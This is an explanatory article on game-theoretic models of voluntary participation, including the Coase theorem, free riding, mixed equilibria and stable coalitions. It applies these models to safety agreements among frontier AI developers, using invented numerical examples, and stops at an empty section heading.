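# Two-stage participation games and voluntary AI safety agreements

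## Safety as a shared benefit, and what "voluntary", "non-binding" and "costless" mean

A two-stage participation game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In the first stage, each player independently chooses whether to join an agreement. In the second, those who joined bargain over its terms, while the others do as they please. Economists developed the model in the 1980s and have applied it largely to environmental treaties, since no world authority can oblige a country to sign one. Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable systems of their day, face much the same sequence when they consider a common safety agreement that no law requires. Each decides whether to sign or stay out, and the signatories then settle how much safety work to do and who pays for it. Game theorists use the model to test the optimistic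 idea that parties who are free to bargain will secure any gain they could share.

### Why each developer spends too little

If one developer's system causes a disaster, its rivals suffer as well. Customers may lose confidence in AI generally, and legislators may respond with rules for the whole industry. A developer that prevents the disaster therefore protects competitors who did nothing to prevent it. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision produces it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk along with the people in the cars. A benefit is a public good when nobody can exclude others from it and one party's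 enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Public trust in AI is an example, because a careless developer benefits from it as much as a careful one.

The chemical industry offers some evidence that firms share a reputation in this way. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how much an accident at one American chemical company harmed other companies. That harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the firms set up a body to regulate themselves. The timing alone would not rule out that the harm shrank because memories of the crisis had faded. Still, the firms acted as if they had a shared reputation to protect. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the American Chemistry Council started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry, and its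 members hoped to improve that opinion by addressing safety and environmental concerns voluntarily.

An accident can also send customers to a competitor, and to that extent the market rewards safety. Askell and colleagues accept that buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, and that liability law and regulation also encourage safety. They doubt that these incentives are strong enough in AI, because buyers cannot inspect a complex model, developers themselves have trouble measuring its risks, little regulation aimed at AI existed when they wrote, and much of the harm would fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

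Some invented figures make the shortfall visible. Take four identical developers. Each unit of safety work, whoever does it, is worth $1 million to every one of the four, because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. The work gets more expensive as it proceeds: a developer that does x units pays x²/2 million dollars, so that at level x a little more work costs x million dollars per unit. Developer 1's payoff, in millions, is then

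(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − x₁²/2.

A developer acting alone counts only its own benefit of $1 million per unit, so it stops at one unit. When all four do this, each ends up with 4 − 0.5 = $3.5 million. If they chose the level together, they would count the full benefit of $4 million per unit and choose four units each, leaving each with 16 − 8 = $8 million.

The poorer outcome, one unit each, is nevertheless the stable one. It is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A developer that moved to four units by itself would fall from $3.5 million to a loss of $1 million. Four units each is not an equilibrium because developers can free ride, which means enjoying the safety that others pay for without contributing. A developer that returns to the single unit it would have done anyway, while the other three stay at four, receives $12.5 million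 instead of $8 million.

These figures leave out speed, which is central to one of the earlier accounts of the problem for AI, by Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI. Safety work takes time. If the first company to market wins the most, a developer that cuts its testing moves up in the race, and its rivals cut theirs to catch up. Everyone ends up in roughly the position they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues do not claim that such a race is certain. Their argument needs at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they cite research in which late entrants often do better. They also assume that companies seek only profit, to examine a worst case, but say they find this implausible.

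Their analysis reduces the choice to two options, cooperate (develop responsibly) or defect. Write a for a developer's payoff when both it and its rival cooperate, b when it cooperates and the rival defects, c when it defects against a cooperating rival, and d when both defect. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating, then cooperation is the better choice when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

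Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five factors that favor cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger a, a larger b, a smaller c and a smaller d. If c exceeds a and d exceeds b, as in the four-developer example, the inequality fails for every value of p, so even a developer certain that its rivals will cooperate does better by cutting corners. In that case, the payoffs must change before trust can help. Repeated dealings can change them, since a developer that cheats today may lose its rivals' cooperation tomorrow, which is why Askell and colleagues consider a one-off game too pessimistic a model.

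### The Coase theorem

Before 1960 the standard remedy for a harmful externality was a tax, or liability for damages. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected could often strike a bargain instead. His central example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm, where a third steer would destroy crops worth $3 a year. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he forgoes that money by keeping the third. The steer costs him $3 in either case, so he keeps it only if it earns more than that on top of his other costs, and the herd is the same size under both laws.

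Other economists later turned this into a theorem. In its usual form, the theorem is that if rights are clear and transaction costs are zero, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome regardless of who first held the rights. Transaction costs are the costs of making a deal, such as finding the other parties, negotiating with them and learning what they want. Here, an outcome is efficient when no other outcome would give the parties a larger total payoff.

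This looks encouraging for AI. Each developer has the right to decide how much testing it does, except where the law requires otherwise. There are few developers at the frontier, and they can talk to one another. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) notes that Coase thought agreement was easier with fewer parties, and *Coasean Keep-away* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers) describes a common assumption that parties who are few and able to communicate will reach an efficient result. In the example above, four developers who move together from one unit to four gain $18 million between them. By the theorem's reasoning, they will find a way to collect that gain without a regulator.

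Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts dozens of versions of the Coase theorem, many of them inconsistent with one another. The version he defends as logically valid requires rational parties and zero transaction costs. He defines transaction costs so broadly that eliminating them requires everyone to know everything relevant about everyone else. A developer would have to know how much each of its rivals would lose from a month's delay. No actual policy question meets that condition, and Medema treats the theorem as a benchmark, an ideal case that can be used to identify what stands in the way of a bargain.

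Free riding is the obvious obstacle to bargaining over a shared benefit. Coase's example has only one farmer. Medema explains that if there were several, each would hope that the others would pay the polluter, because cleaner air benefits everyone, whether or not they paid. He agrees with Baliga and Maskin that the Coase theorem holds only where the bargainers can exclude people who stay out of the bargain from its benefits. Signatories to a safety agreement cannot exclude outsiders from the public trust that the signatories have earned. Defenders of the theorem reply that a party who holds out creates a transaction cost, so the theorem's conditions were never met. This reply keeps the theorem logically consistent, but it gives a group of developers no reason to expect an efficient deal.

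In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that contracting between two players is efficient whether or not the players must take part. But with more than two players and voluntary participation, they find situations in which every equilibrium that meets their consistency condition is inefficient.

### Voluntary, non-binding, costless

Discussions of safety pledges often run these three words together. They describe different things.

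An agreement is "voluntary" if no one can compel a developer to join it, and "non-binding" if no outside authority enforces its terms on those who do. An ordinary contract is voluntary but binding. Nobody can force Coase's cattle-raiser to sell the farmer a promise to keep only two steers, but a court will enforce that promise once he has taken the money. Deryugina and colleagues list enforcement by the courts among Coase's unstated assumptions. Responsible Care was both voluntary and non-binding, because no regulator was prepared to punish a chemical company that neglected its commitments. Askell and colleagues contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body run by the American nuclear industry. The institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. Observers generally consider the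 nuclear scheme more successful than Responsible Care, and Askell and colleagues suggest that the sanctions may be the reason.

"Costless" is the most slippery of the three, because writers attach it to three separate activities.

| What is costless | What this means for a safety agreement |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Developers lose no time or money in negotiating, and have nothing to find out about one another |
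| Enforcement | Someone holds each signatory to its promise, at no expense to anyone |
| Making the pledge | A developer can announce a commitment without giving anything up at that moment |

Medema's condition of zero transaction costs applies to bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, focus on enforcement instead, and state the theorem as the claim that costless enforcement of voluntary agreements yields efficient outcomes. Game theorists call a pledge that costs nothing to make "cheap talk". Making a pledge costless doesn't help efficiency, because a developer that means to break its word can make the same announcement as one that means to keep it. Askell and colleagues quote a commitment that OpenAI published in 2018: if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable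 as people) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Publishing that commitment cost OpenAI very little, but keeping it could mean losing its place in the market.

The classic two-stage model, to which Dixit and Olson gave an influential form, assumes that enforcement is free among those who join, so signatories carry out whatever they agree in the bargaining stage. Only the decision to join is voluntary. Analysts solve for it by backward induction, working out the last stage of the game first and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. In the four-player example, a developer deciding whether to join would first calculate that the other three would settle on three units each without it. It would then compare the $9.5 million it could earn as an outsider with the $8 million it would earn as the fourth signatory.

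A non-binding pledge is a harder case because it adds a compliance stage, in which developers that have signed are still tempted to do less than they promised. An enforceable contract removes that temptation. If all four developers have pledged four units each, any one of them can gain $4.5 million by returning to one unit while the others stay at four. Full participation already fails in a model with perfect enforcement, so there is little reason to expect it without enforcement.

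### Efficient for whom

The public also has a stake in AI safety but takes no part when developers bargain. In Coase's example, the farmer whose crops are at risk negotiates with the cattle-raiser, so their bargain takes the damage into account. An agreement among developers is like a deal among several cattle-raisers without the farmer. Askell and colleagues point out that biased pretrial assessment software harms defendants, not the courts that buy it, and that future generations cannot penalise anyone for the harm today's systems cause them.

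Suppose that in the same four-developer example, each unit of safety work is also worth $4 million to the public. Each unit is then worth $8 million to society, and the level that maximises the total rises from four units per developer to eight.

| Units of safety work by each developer | Payoff to each developer ($ million) | Benefit to the public ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
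| 1 (each acts alone) | 3.5 | 16 | 30 |
| 4 (best for the developers) | 8 | 64 | 96 |
| 8 (best for society) | 0 | 128 | 128 |

Askell and colleagues describe the harm from a race in terms of the same two gaps: safety falls below the social optimum and below the level the companies themselves would prefer. Bargaining among developers can at best close the gap between one unit and four. That would also be a large improvement for the public, though cooperation among companies does not always benefit outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention price wars, in which competition hurts firms and benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end them. Participation models generally count only the players' payoffs, so the efficient safety level in such a model of the developers is four units each, and harm to the public is included only if a modeller adds it.

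Developers would not volunteer for eight units, because each would earn nothing at that level, compared with $3.5 million with no agreement. Moving from four units to eight gains the public $64 million and loses the developers only $32 million in total, so the public could in principle pay for the extra safety. But each of the public's many millions of members would benefit whether or not they paid, so they would face the same free-rider problem as the developers, on a far larger scale.

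## The two-stage game: deciding to join, then bargaining

In the four-developer example, each company could do as much or as little safety work as it liked, but other safety measures are all-or-nothing. For example, a shared laboratory that tests new models for dangerous abilities before release cannot open with only half the money it needs. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) describes the good in Dixit and Olson's model as all-or-nothing. This restriction makes the model somewhat less realistic, but it means we only have to work out whether enough players join.

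Dixit and Olson argue that earlier treatments of the Coase theorem overlooked the full meaning of "voluntary". Under their definition, a player can decide to stay away before anyone has made it an offer. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find that this definition lets a player commit to ignoring other people's offers for as long as it likes, but prevents a player that has done so from making an offer of its own. They think nobody should dispute the freedom to ignore offers, but they call the ban on making them more debatable. An AI developer that boycotted the talks could still write to the others and promise to join if they covered its share of the costs, but in the model it can only join or stay out.

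### The bargaining stage

Suppose N developers are considering a safety measure that costs C in total and is worth V to each of them, whether or not they help to pay for it. Write M for the smallest group for which the measure pays:

(M − 1)V < C < MV.

A group of M developers gets more out of the measure than it costs, and a group of M − 1 does not.

In an invented example, a testing laboratory costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. All payoffs below are in millions of dollars. Two developers would not build the laboratory, since it is worth only 8 to them together, but three would, since it is worth 12 to them, so M is 3. The laboratory is worth 20 to all five, so opening it is efficient and yields a total gain of 10.

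Backward induction starts with the bargaining stage. If bargaining and enforcement are costless, the signatories do whatever is best for them as a group. If there are only one or two signatories, they don't reach a deal. If there are three or more, they build the laboratory and split the cost equally because they are identical.

| Signatories | Does the laboratory open? | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all five |
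|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.67 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | no outsiders | 10 |

The total is 10 whenever the laboratory opens, so efficiency in this game requires only three developers to join. Additional signatories affect only how the developers share the gain, and outsiders always get the largest share. According to Ellingsen and Paltseva, the basic idea behind Dixit and Olson's result is that a free rider always does better than those who provide the good.

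### The participation stage

A developer deciding whether to join has to guess how many of the other four will join. Joining raises its payoff only if exactly two of them do, and then only from 0 to 0.67. In that case the developer is pivotal, meaning that its decision determines whether the laboratory opens. If three others join, the laboratory opens anyway, and joining cuts the developer's payoff from 4 to 1.5. If all four others join, joining cuts it from 4 to 2. If fewer than two others join, the laboratory fails whatever the developer does.

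A group of three signatories is in equilibrium. Each signatory gets 0.67 and would get nothing if it left, because the other two would abandon the project. Each outsider gets 4 and would get 1.5 if it joined. Groups of four or five are not in equilibrium, because any signatory could leave and still have the laboratory. A group of two is not either, because any outsider would gain by becoming the third signatory.

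Nobody joining is also an equilibrium. A developer that joined alone would have no one to share the cost with and would get 0, the same as if it had stayed out. By the same reasoning, exactly one developer joining is an equilibrium too, since no developer would gain by changing its decision. The five together lose 10, even though each responds sensibly to what it expects the others to do.

### Leaving it to chance

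In the equilibrium with three signatories, identical developers behave differently, and each knows whether to join. If nothing distinguishes them and they cannot agree beforehand on who will join, it is more natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all follow the same rule. That rule can be a mixed strategy, which is a plan to take each available action with some probability. Here, each developer joins with probability p and stays out otherwise. Real executives do not decide at random whether to sign a safety agreement, but p can also stand for how likely a developer's rivals think it is to sign.

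A developer will leave its choice to chance only if joining and staying out are equally good for it. If joining were better it would simply join. The gain from being pivotal must therefore equal the loss from paying for a laboratory that would have opened anyway:

6p²(1 − p)² × 0.67 = 4p³(1 − p) × 2.5 + p⁴ × 2.

On the left is the probability that exactly two of the four others join, times the 0.67 that a pivotal developer gains. On the right are the probabilities that three and four others join, times what joining costs in each case (4 − 1.5 and 4 − 2). Apart from p = 0, where nobody joins, the equation reduces to

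6p² − 9p + 2 = 0,

whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.27.

With five developers each joining 27% of the time, the laboratory opens about 13% of the time. Nobody joins in 21% of cases, one developer joins in 38%, and two join in 28%, so the project falls one developer short more than twice as often as it succeeds. Each developer expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 2 if all five joined and split the cost, so seven-eighths of the possible gain is lost even though the developers who join bargain perfectly.

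Adding developers makes things worse. A little algebra turns the indifference condition into a form that is easy to solve for any N:

(MV − C) × Pr(exactly M join) = C × Pr(more than M join).

In the laboratory example, MV − C is 2 and C is 10, so the chance that more than three developers join must be one-fifth of the chance that exactly three do. The table keeps the laboratory's cost and its value to each developer fixed and changes only the number of developers.

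| Developers (N) | Chance that each joins | Chance that the laboratory opens | Expected payoff to each | Payoff to each if all join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 44% | 23% | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 27% | 13% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 6 | 20% | 9% | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 9% | 6% | 0.17 | 3 |
| 20 | 4% | 4% | 0.15 | 3.5 |

With three developers, the laboratory needs every one of them, so none can hope to free-ride and they can all join with certainty. A fourth developer adds $4 million of benefit and no cost, yet the chance of success falls to 23%, because each developer now has reason to hope that the other three will manage without it.

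Wakayama and Yamato report that Dixit and Olson found the same decline by simulation, and that Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, later supported it with analysis and laboratory experiments. Wakayama and Yamato prove that participation declines as the number of players grows when players can provide any amount of the good. Participation starts much higher in their two-player example, where each player joins about 95% of the time. Joining lowers a player's payoff by 0.29 if the other player has also joined, but raises it by 5.43 if the other has stayed out. A player therefore gains little by free riding and loses a lot if neither joins. For AI developers, the comparison suggests that participation depends heavily on how bad each of them thinks having no agreement would be.

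A cheaper measure can be far less likely to happen, even though it is a better bargain for the group. If the laboratory in the five-developer example costs $8.4 million instead of $10 million, it still takes three developers to make it worthwhile, but they have $3.6 million to share instead of $2 million, and the chance of success rises to about 37%. If the cost falls a little further, to $7.9 million, two developers are enough. They would have only $0.1 million to share, so there is almost no reward for being pivotal, and the chance of success drops to about 0.15%. At $18 million, by contrast, the laboratory needs all five developers. Each is pivotal if the others join, so all can sign with confidence, although each gains only $0.4 million. The drop is so sharp because the example assumes that every developer values the laboratory at exactly $4 million and knows that the others do. If values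 differed or were uncertain, the chance of success would not fall so suddenly at one particular cost.

Comparison with an older model suggests that bargaining makes the laboratory more likely to open. Dixit and Olson cite Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal's 1984 paper, *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. Wakayama and Yamato explain that its players contribute to an all-or-nothing good instead of bargaining over it, in one version with a refund if the contributions fall short and in another without. To apply this to the laboratory, suppose that every developer that joins owes a fixed $3.33 million, a third of the cost. With refunds, each joins with probability 0.22 and the laboratory opens 7% of the time, roughly half as often as with bargaining. Bargaining helps because a fourth or fifth signatory reduces everybody's bill, which doesn't happen with a fixed fee.

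Without refunds, a developer also risks losing its fee on a failed project. It would contribute only if it thought the chance of being pivotal was at least 83%. When four rivals each contribute independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly two contribute is never more than 37.5%. So nobody contributes in any equilibrium where all five follow the same rule. Bargaining among the developers who join therefore improves on a simple collection, but too few developers still join.

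### Which equilibrium to expect

The same five developers, with the same laboratory and the same payoffs, can end up with a total of 10, 1.27 or 0. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes "ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient" in their model. The outcomes vary because the test for an equilibrium leaves out how the players came to expect one another's choices. In the equilibrium where three developers sign, each signer is sure that two particular rivals will sign too, and in the one where none signs, each developer is sure that nobody else will. In the mixed equilibrium, developers cannot tell which of their rivals will sign.

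Whether the Coase theorem holds when participation is voluntary then depends on which expectations are reasonable. Ellingsen and Paltseva note that defenders of the theorem can object that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so intelligent players who want to avoid waste should coordinate on one of them.

One answer is that the efficient equilibrium does not determine which players must join. Five developers can form ten different groups of three, and all ten are equilibria. Nothing in the game favours one group over another, and each developer prefers a group that excludes it, because an outsider gets six times as much as a signatory. Wakayama and Yamato focus on the mixed equilibrium partly because identical players would find it hard to coordinate on an equilibrium in which they behave differently.

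Actual developers are not identical, and that weakens the answer. A company with a much larger market share has more to lose from a scandal and may be an obvious candidate to sign. The order of decisions can also determine who joins. Suppose the five announce their decisions publicly, one after another. The first two can stay out, knowing that at least three developers remain and only three need to join. The last three each sign because the laboratory would otherwise fail. This outcome is efficient, but it rewards whoever refuses earliest. If nobody has fixed the order in advance, developers that understand the game will compete to be the first to rule out joining, and the laboratory will fail if three of them do so at once.

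A public lottery to choose which three of the five developers join would be fairer. Each developer named in the draw knows that the laboratory will fail without it, so it prefers to join if it expects the other two to do so. The two developers not named prefer to stay out. Before the draw, each developer expects a payoff of 2, the same as under an equal split, and joining remains voluntary. This is a serious reply to Dixit and Olson, provided that the draw is final. If a named developer can refuse and bring about a new draw, it can give up 0.67 now for an expected payoff of 2 a little later, and it will do so unless the delay greatly reduces the value of that later payoff.

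An organiser can do more when there are many players. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups whose members have private information and find it costly to take part, and which succeed only if a certain fraction do. It looks for the best scheme in which members are willing to report honestly and follow the organiser's recommendations. In large groups, a simple organisation based on volunteers comes close to this best scheme. But as the group grows without limit, the probability of success tends to either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction shrinks. Even when it tends to zero, organised groups of limited size can do substantially better than unorganised ones. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the paper's modest lesson for them is that organising who joins can help.

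Ellingsen and Paltseva respond to the coordination objection by constructing a case in which no efficient equilibrium exists. Two families share an island that has no electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they would buy the better cable and gain 8 each. But one family can refuse to join the purchase, wait for the other to install a cable, and then negotiate for access. If the two split the value of that access equally, the buyer nets 4 from the better cable and 5 from the cheaper one, so it chooses the cheaper one. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by joining.

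If both families refuse, they get nothing. In each equilibrium that does not involve chance, exactly one family refuses and the island gets the worse cable, which lowers the combined gain slightly, from 16 to 15. The owner of the cable can exclude the neighbour, so defenders of the Coase theorem cannot blame the failure on a lack of exclusion. Some safety measures also allow exclusion. Developers that built a testing laboratory together could stop outsiders from using it, though not from benefiting from the public trust it creates, and an outsider might still prefer to buy access later.

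### Meeting again after a failure

If there is only one meeting, failure is final. In practice, if only two developers showed up, they could call another meeting for the following month. In the laboratory example, the chance to try again can lead to full participation without compulsion.

Suppose that in each round every developer either attends or stays away. Those present can sign and build the laboratory, which ends the game, or adjourn until the next round. Suppose also that everyone expects all five to attend next time. If one developer stays away now, hoping to free-ride, the other four can sign at once and receive 1.5 each. If they adjourn, they will each receive 2 in the next round, minus any loss from the delay, so they do better to wait if that loss is less than 0.5.

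The absent developer has then only delayed its payoff of 2, so if it loses anything by waiting, it prefers to attend the first meeting. All five developers therefore attend, split the cost equally and open the laboratory. The arrangement works because it makes every developer pivotal. Three signatories would be enough to make the laboratory worthwhile, but no group smaller than five is willing to go ahead, so no developer can free-ride on the others.

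The threat to adjourn is also credible. The four would wait because they expect a better deal with five, not because they are willing to harm themselves to punish the absentee. The threat works only if delay is harmful enough that the absentee would rather come today than next month, but not so harmful that the others would refuse to wait.

Repetition doesn't eliminate the worse equilibria, however. If each developer expects nobody else to attend any meeting, attending is still pointless. The efficient equilibrium is also vulnerable to a developer that can refuse permanently. If one rival will never join, the other four choose between a payoff of 1.5 and nothing, so they sign. Ellingsen and Paltseva seem to allow such a refusal, since they take voluntariness to mean that a player may ignore offers for as long as it wishes. But a developer may not be able to make its refusal believable. A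 chief executive who rules out any industry agreement this year can change course the next, and rivals that expect this have reason to hold out.

### Why very small costs matter

Dixit and Olson conclude that the efficient equilibrium in their model "is not robust to even very small transaction costs". The laboratory example helps explain, in two ways, how costs that are trivial compared with the benefits can undermine this equilibrium.

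Consider first the willingness to wait for an absentee. When all developers but one are present, each of them would save

C/(N − 1) − C/N = C/(N(N − 1))

by holding out for the last. With five developers the saving is $500,000 each, and they can afford a good deal of legal work and delay before it stops being worthwhile. With ten it is about $111,000. With twenty it is only $26,000, because the twentieth contribution makes so little difference to anyone's bill. If another round of talks would cost each company $30,000 in staff time, nineteen developers will sign without the twentieth. Any of them can foresee this and decide to be the one that stays away. Full participation is then no longer an equilibrium, although the laboratory would bring the twenty developers a total gain of $70 million.

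The laboratory might still open. At $30,000 a round, eighteen signatories can sustain an agreement, since seventeen would save about $33,000 each by waiting for the eighteenth. But two developers would then free-ride, and nothing determines which two. Full participation avoided that problem by treating all the developers alike. Without it, they again have to choose among unequal equilibria or leave the outcome to chance.

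Small costs are even more damaging when the developers leave joining to chance. In the single meeting with five developers, the mixed equilibrium required the expected gain from being pivotal to equal the expected loss from paying unnecessarily. If each developer must also pay a fixed sum to attend, whether or not a deal follows, the gain has to cover that sum as well. However likely the others are to join, the gain exceeds the loss by at most about $37,000, which is less than 1% of what the laboratory is worth to each developer. If attending costs more than that, the developers aren't willing to mix at any value of p above zero, and the only equilibrium in which they all follow the same rule is the one where nobody attends. With ten developers, a cost of about $22,000 is enough to have this effect.

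A group of three developers who know who the members are is much more stable. Each gains $670,000 by attending, so a $37,000 cost does not deter it. Small transaction costs therefore prevent some efficient outcomes but not others, depending on whether each developer knows that the project needs its participation. This favours small groups with clear roles over an industry whose members are all waiting to see who else will sign.

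Costs can prevent an agreement even between two parties. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2001) examines costs that the parties must pay before they can negotiate, such as the cost of preparing for talks. Suppose two developers could together gain 10 from a deal and would split it equally, but preparing costs one of them 6 and the other 1. The deal is worth 3 after all costs, but the first developer would spend 6 to get 5, so it doesn't negotiate. Its partner would have no reason to compensate it once the money was spent, which economists call a hold-up problem.

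Anderlini and Felli argue that negotiating beforehand over who pays for the preparation, as a believer in the Coase theorem would suggest, has its own costs, which create a new hold-up problem. *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli 1999) also finds that at some levels of cost, the only equilibrium is never to reach an agreement, although one would be efficient. Even where agreement is possible, the model always has another equilibrium without it. The two-developer example does not support the claim about very small costs, because its costs are large relative to the gain. It does illustrate the source of the difficulty, which is that the parties must pay to enter a negotiation before they know what they will get out of it.

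Evidence from a different model suggests that the kind of benefit matters. *Public good provision in a repeated game* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2007) adds a small fixed cost of participation to Pecorino's earlier model of industries that lobby repeatedly for tariffs, in which even a large group could keep up cooperation. With this cost, cooperation has to break down once the group is large enough. But if members consume the shared good directly, and each one's consumption leaves less for the others, large groups can cooperate despite the cost. Neither case matches AI safety very well, since one developer's enjoyment of public trust leaves as much for its rivals. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that small costs make cooperation fragile in every repeated game.

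### Compelling developers to attend

Dixit and Olson finish by outlining "a kind of coercion that restores efficiency". In the laboratory example, a fairly light form would be enough. A government could require all five developers to attend the bargaining and forbid any of them to settle without the rest. A developer that rejected the terms would then have no laboratory, whereas before it could have stayed out and had one at its rivals' expense. If contracts were enforceable, the five would agree to build the laboratory and would receive 2 each.

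The government would not need to know what the laboratory was worth to anyone, or decide how to share the cost. It would only have to check that every developer attended the negotiations and prevent side deals. That is far less than a regulator needs to set a safety level itself. Without the ban on side deals, compulsory attendance would change nothing, because four developers could leave and sign an agreement among themselves, and the fifth could free-ride again.

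Developers might welcome compulsion if they expect to end up in the mixed equilibrium, because it would raise each one's expected payoff from 0.25 to 2. But a developer that is confident of being one of two outsiders would expect its payoff to fall from 4 to 2. The developers cannot solve the participation problem by agreeing among themselves to submit to compulsion, because each would have to decide whether to sign that agreement, and one that declined could again hope that enough of the others would build the laboratory without it.

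## How much safety a stable group of signatories delivers

The testing laboratory either opened or it didn't, so an agreement succeeded once enough developers joined. But most safety work can be done in varying amounts. For example, a developer can test a model for two weeks or ten. How much each signatory is willing to do depends on how many others have signed.

The opening example suits this case, now with five developers instead of four. Each developer's payoff, in millions of dollars like all the payoffs below, is still

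Q − x²/2,

where x is its own safety work and Q is the total for all five. Q is 5 if each acts alone and 25 if all five act together. An agreement among some of them gives a total between those two.

### A test from the study of cartels

A group of signatories is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A stable coalition meets both conditions. Write S(n) for a signatory's payoff when n developers have signed, and O(n) for an outsider's. A group of n is stable if

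S(n) ≥ O(n − 1) and O(n) ≥ S(n + 1).

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, used these conditions to find out whether a cartel can last. In their model, some firms in an industry restrict their output to raise the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Firms outside the cartel always earn more than firms inside it. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same difficulty with mergers, whose promoters can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

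A cartel can still be stable, because a firm that leaves causes the price to fall and may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a finite number of identical firms can always form a stable cartel. Their proof adds firms one at a time until no outsider wants to join. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms.

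Pollution treaties raise the same problem, because countries that refuse to sign still breathe the cleaner air. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro, 1993) found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

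Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, compare the problem of reaching an environmental agreement to the game of chicken. Each country would like the others to do the work, but would sign rather than see no agreement at all, so some sign and some don't. Earlier writers had treated the problem as a prisoners' dilemma in which nobody cooperates.

### Why signing stops at three

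Signatories in a group of n count the benefit to all n of them, so each does n units. Each outsider counts only its own benefit, so it does one unit whatever the signatories do.

| Signatories | Total safety (Q) | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | no signatories | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
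| 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | no outsiders | 62.5 |

The five developers do best collectively when all of them sign, but any one of them could then raise its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5 by leaving. Leaving a group of four would raise a developer's payoff from 9 to 10.5. A member of a group of three would get 6.5 whether it stayed or left.

The limit of three has nothing to do with there being five developers. When one member leaves a group of n, it cuts its own work from n units to one, a drop of n − 1. The other n − 1 members now have one fewer beneficiary to count, so each cuts its work by one unit. Total safety falls by 2(n − 1), and the leaver loses that many million dollars. Its own costs fall from n²/2 to 1/2, which saves it

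(n² − 1)/2 = (n − 1)(n + 1)/2.

A signatory gains by leaving if the saving exceeds the loss. Dividing both by n − 1 gives (n + 1)/2 > 2, or n > 3. This condition does not depend on the number of developers in the industry.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, derive the same result and work out how much of the possible gain three signatories achieve. With N developers, the share is

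12(N − 2) / (N(N − 1)²).

With five developers, the agreement raises the total payoff by 18 out of a possible 40, or 45%. With ten, it raises total safety from 10 to 16, when the best level is 100, and secures about 12% of the possible gain in total payoff. The agreement raises the total payoff by more in the larger industry because seven outsiders benefit instead of two, but the possible gain from full cooperation grows much faster.

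The stable group has three members only because Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent party joins, and the third member is exactly indifferent. If signing costs anything, even a lawyer's fee, the third developer stays out, and the remaining two secure 17.5% of the possible gain among five developers.

These results also depend on signatories keeping their word. Suppose one of three signatories secretly goes back to one unit while the other two carry on with three. It receives 8.5, instead of the 6.5 it would get by keeping its promise. Leaving openly would earn it only 6.5, because the other two would notice and cut back to two units each, not as a punishment but because that is the best level for a group of two. A coalition is stable in this sense if no member gains by leaving openly, but its members may still gain by cheating.

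### What the limit of three depends on

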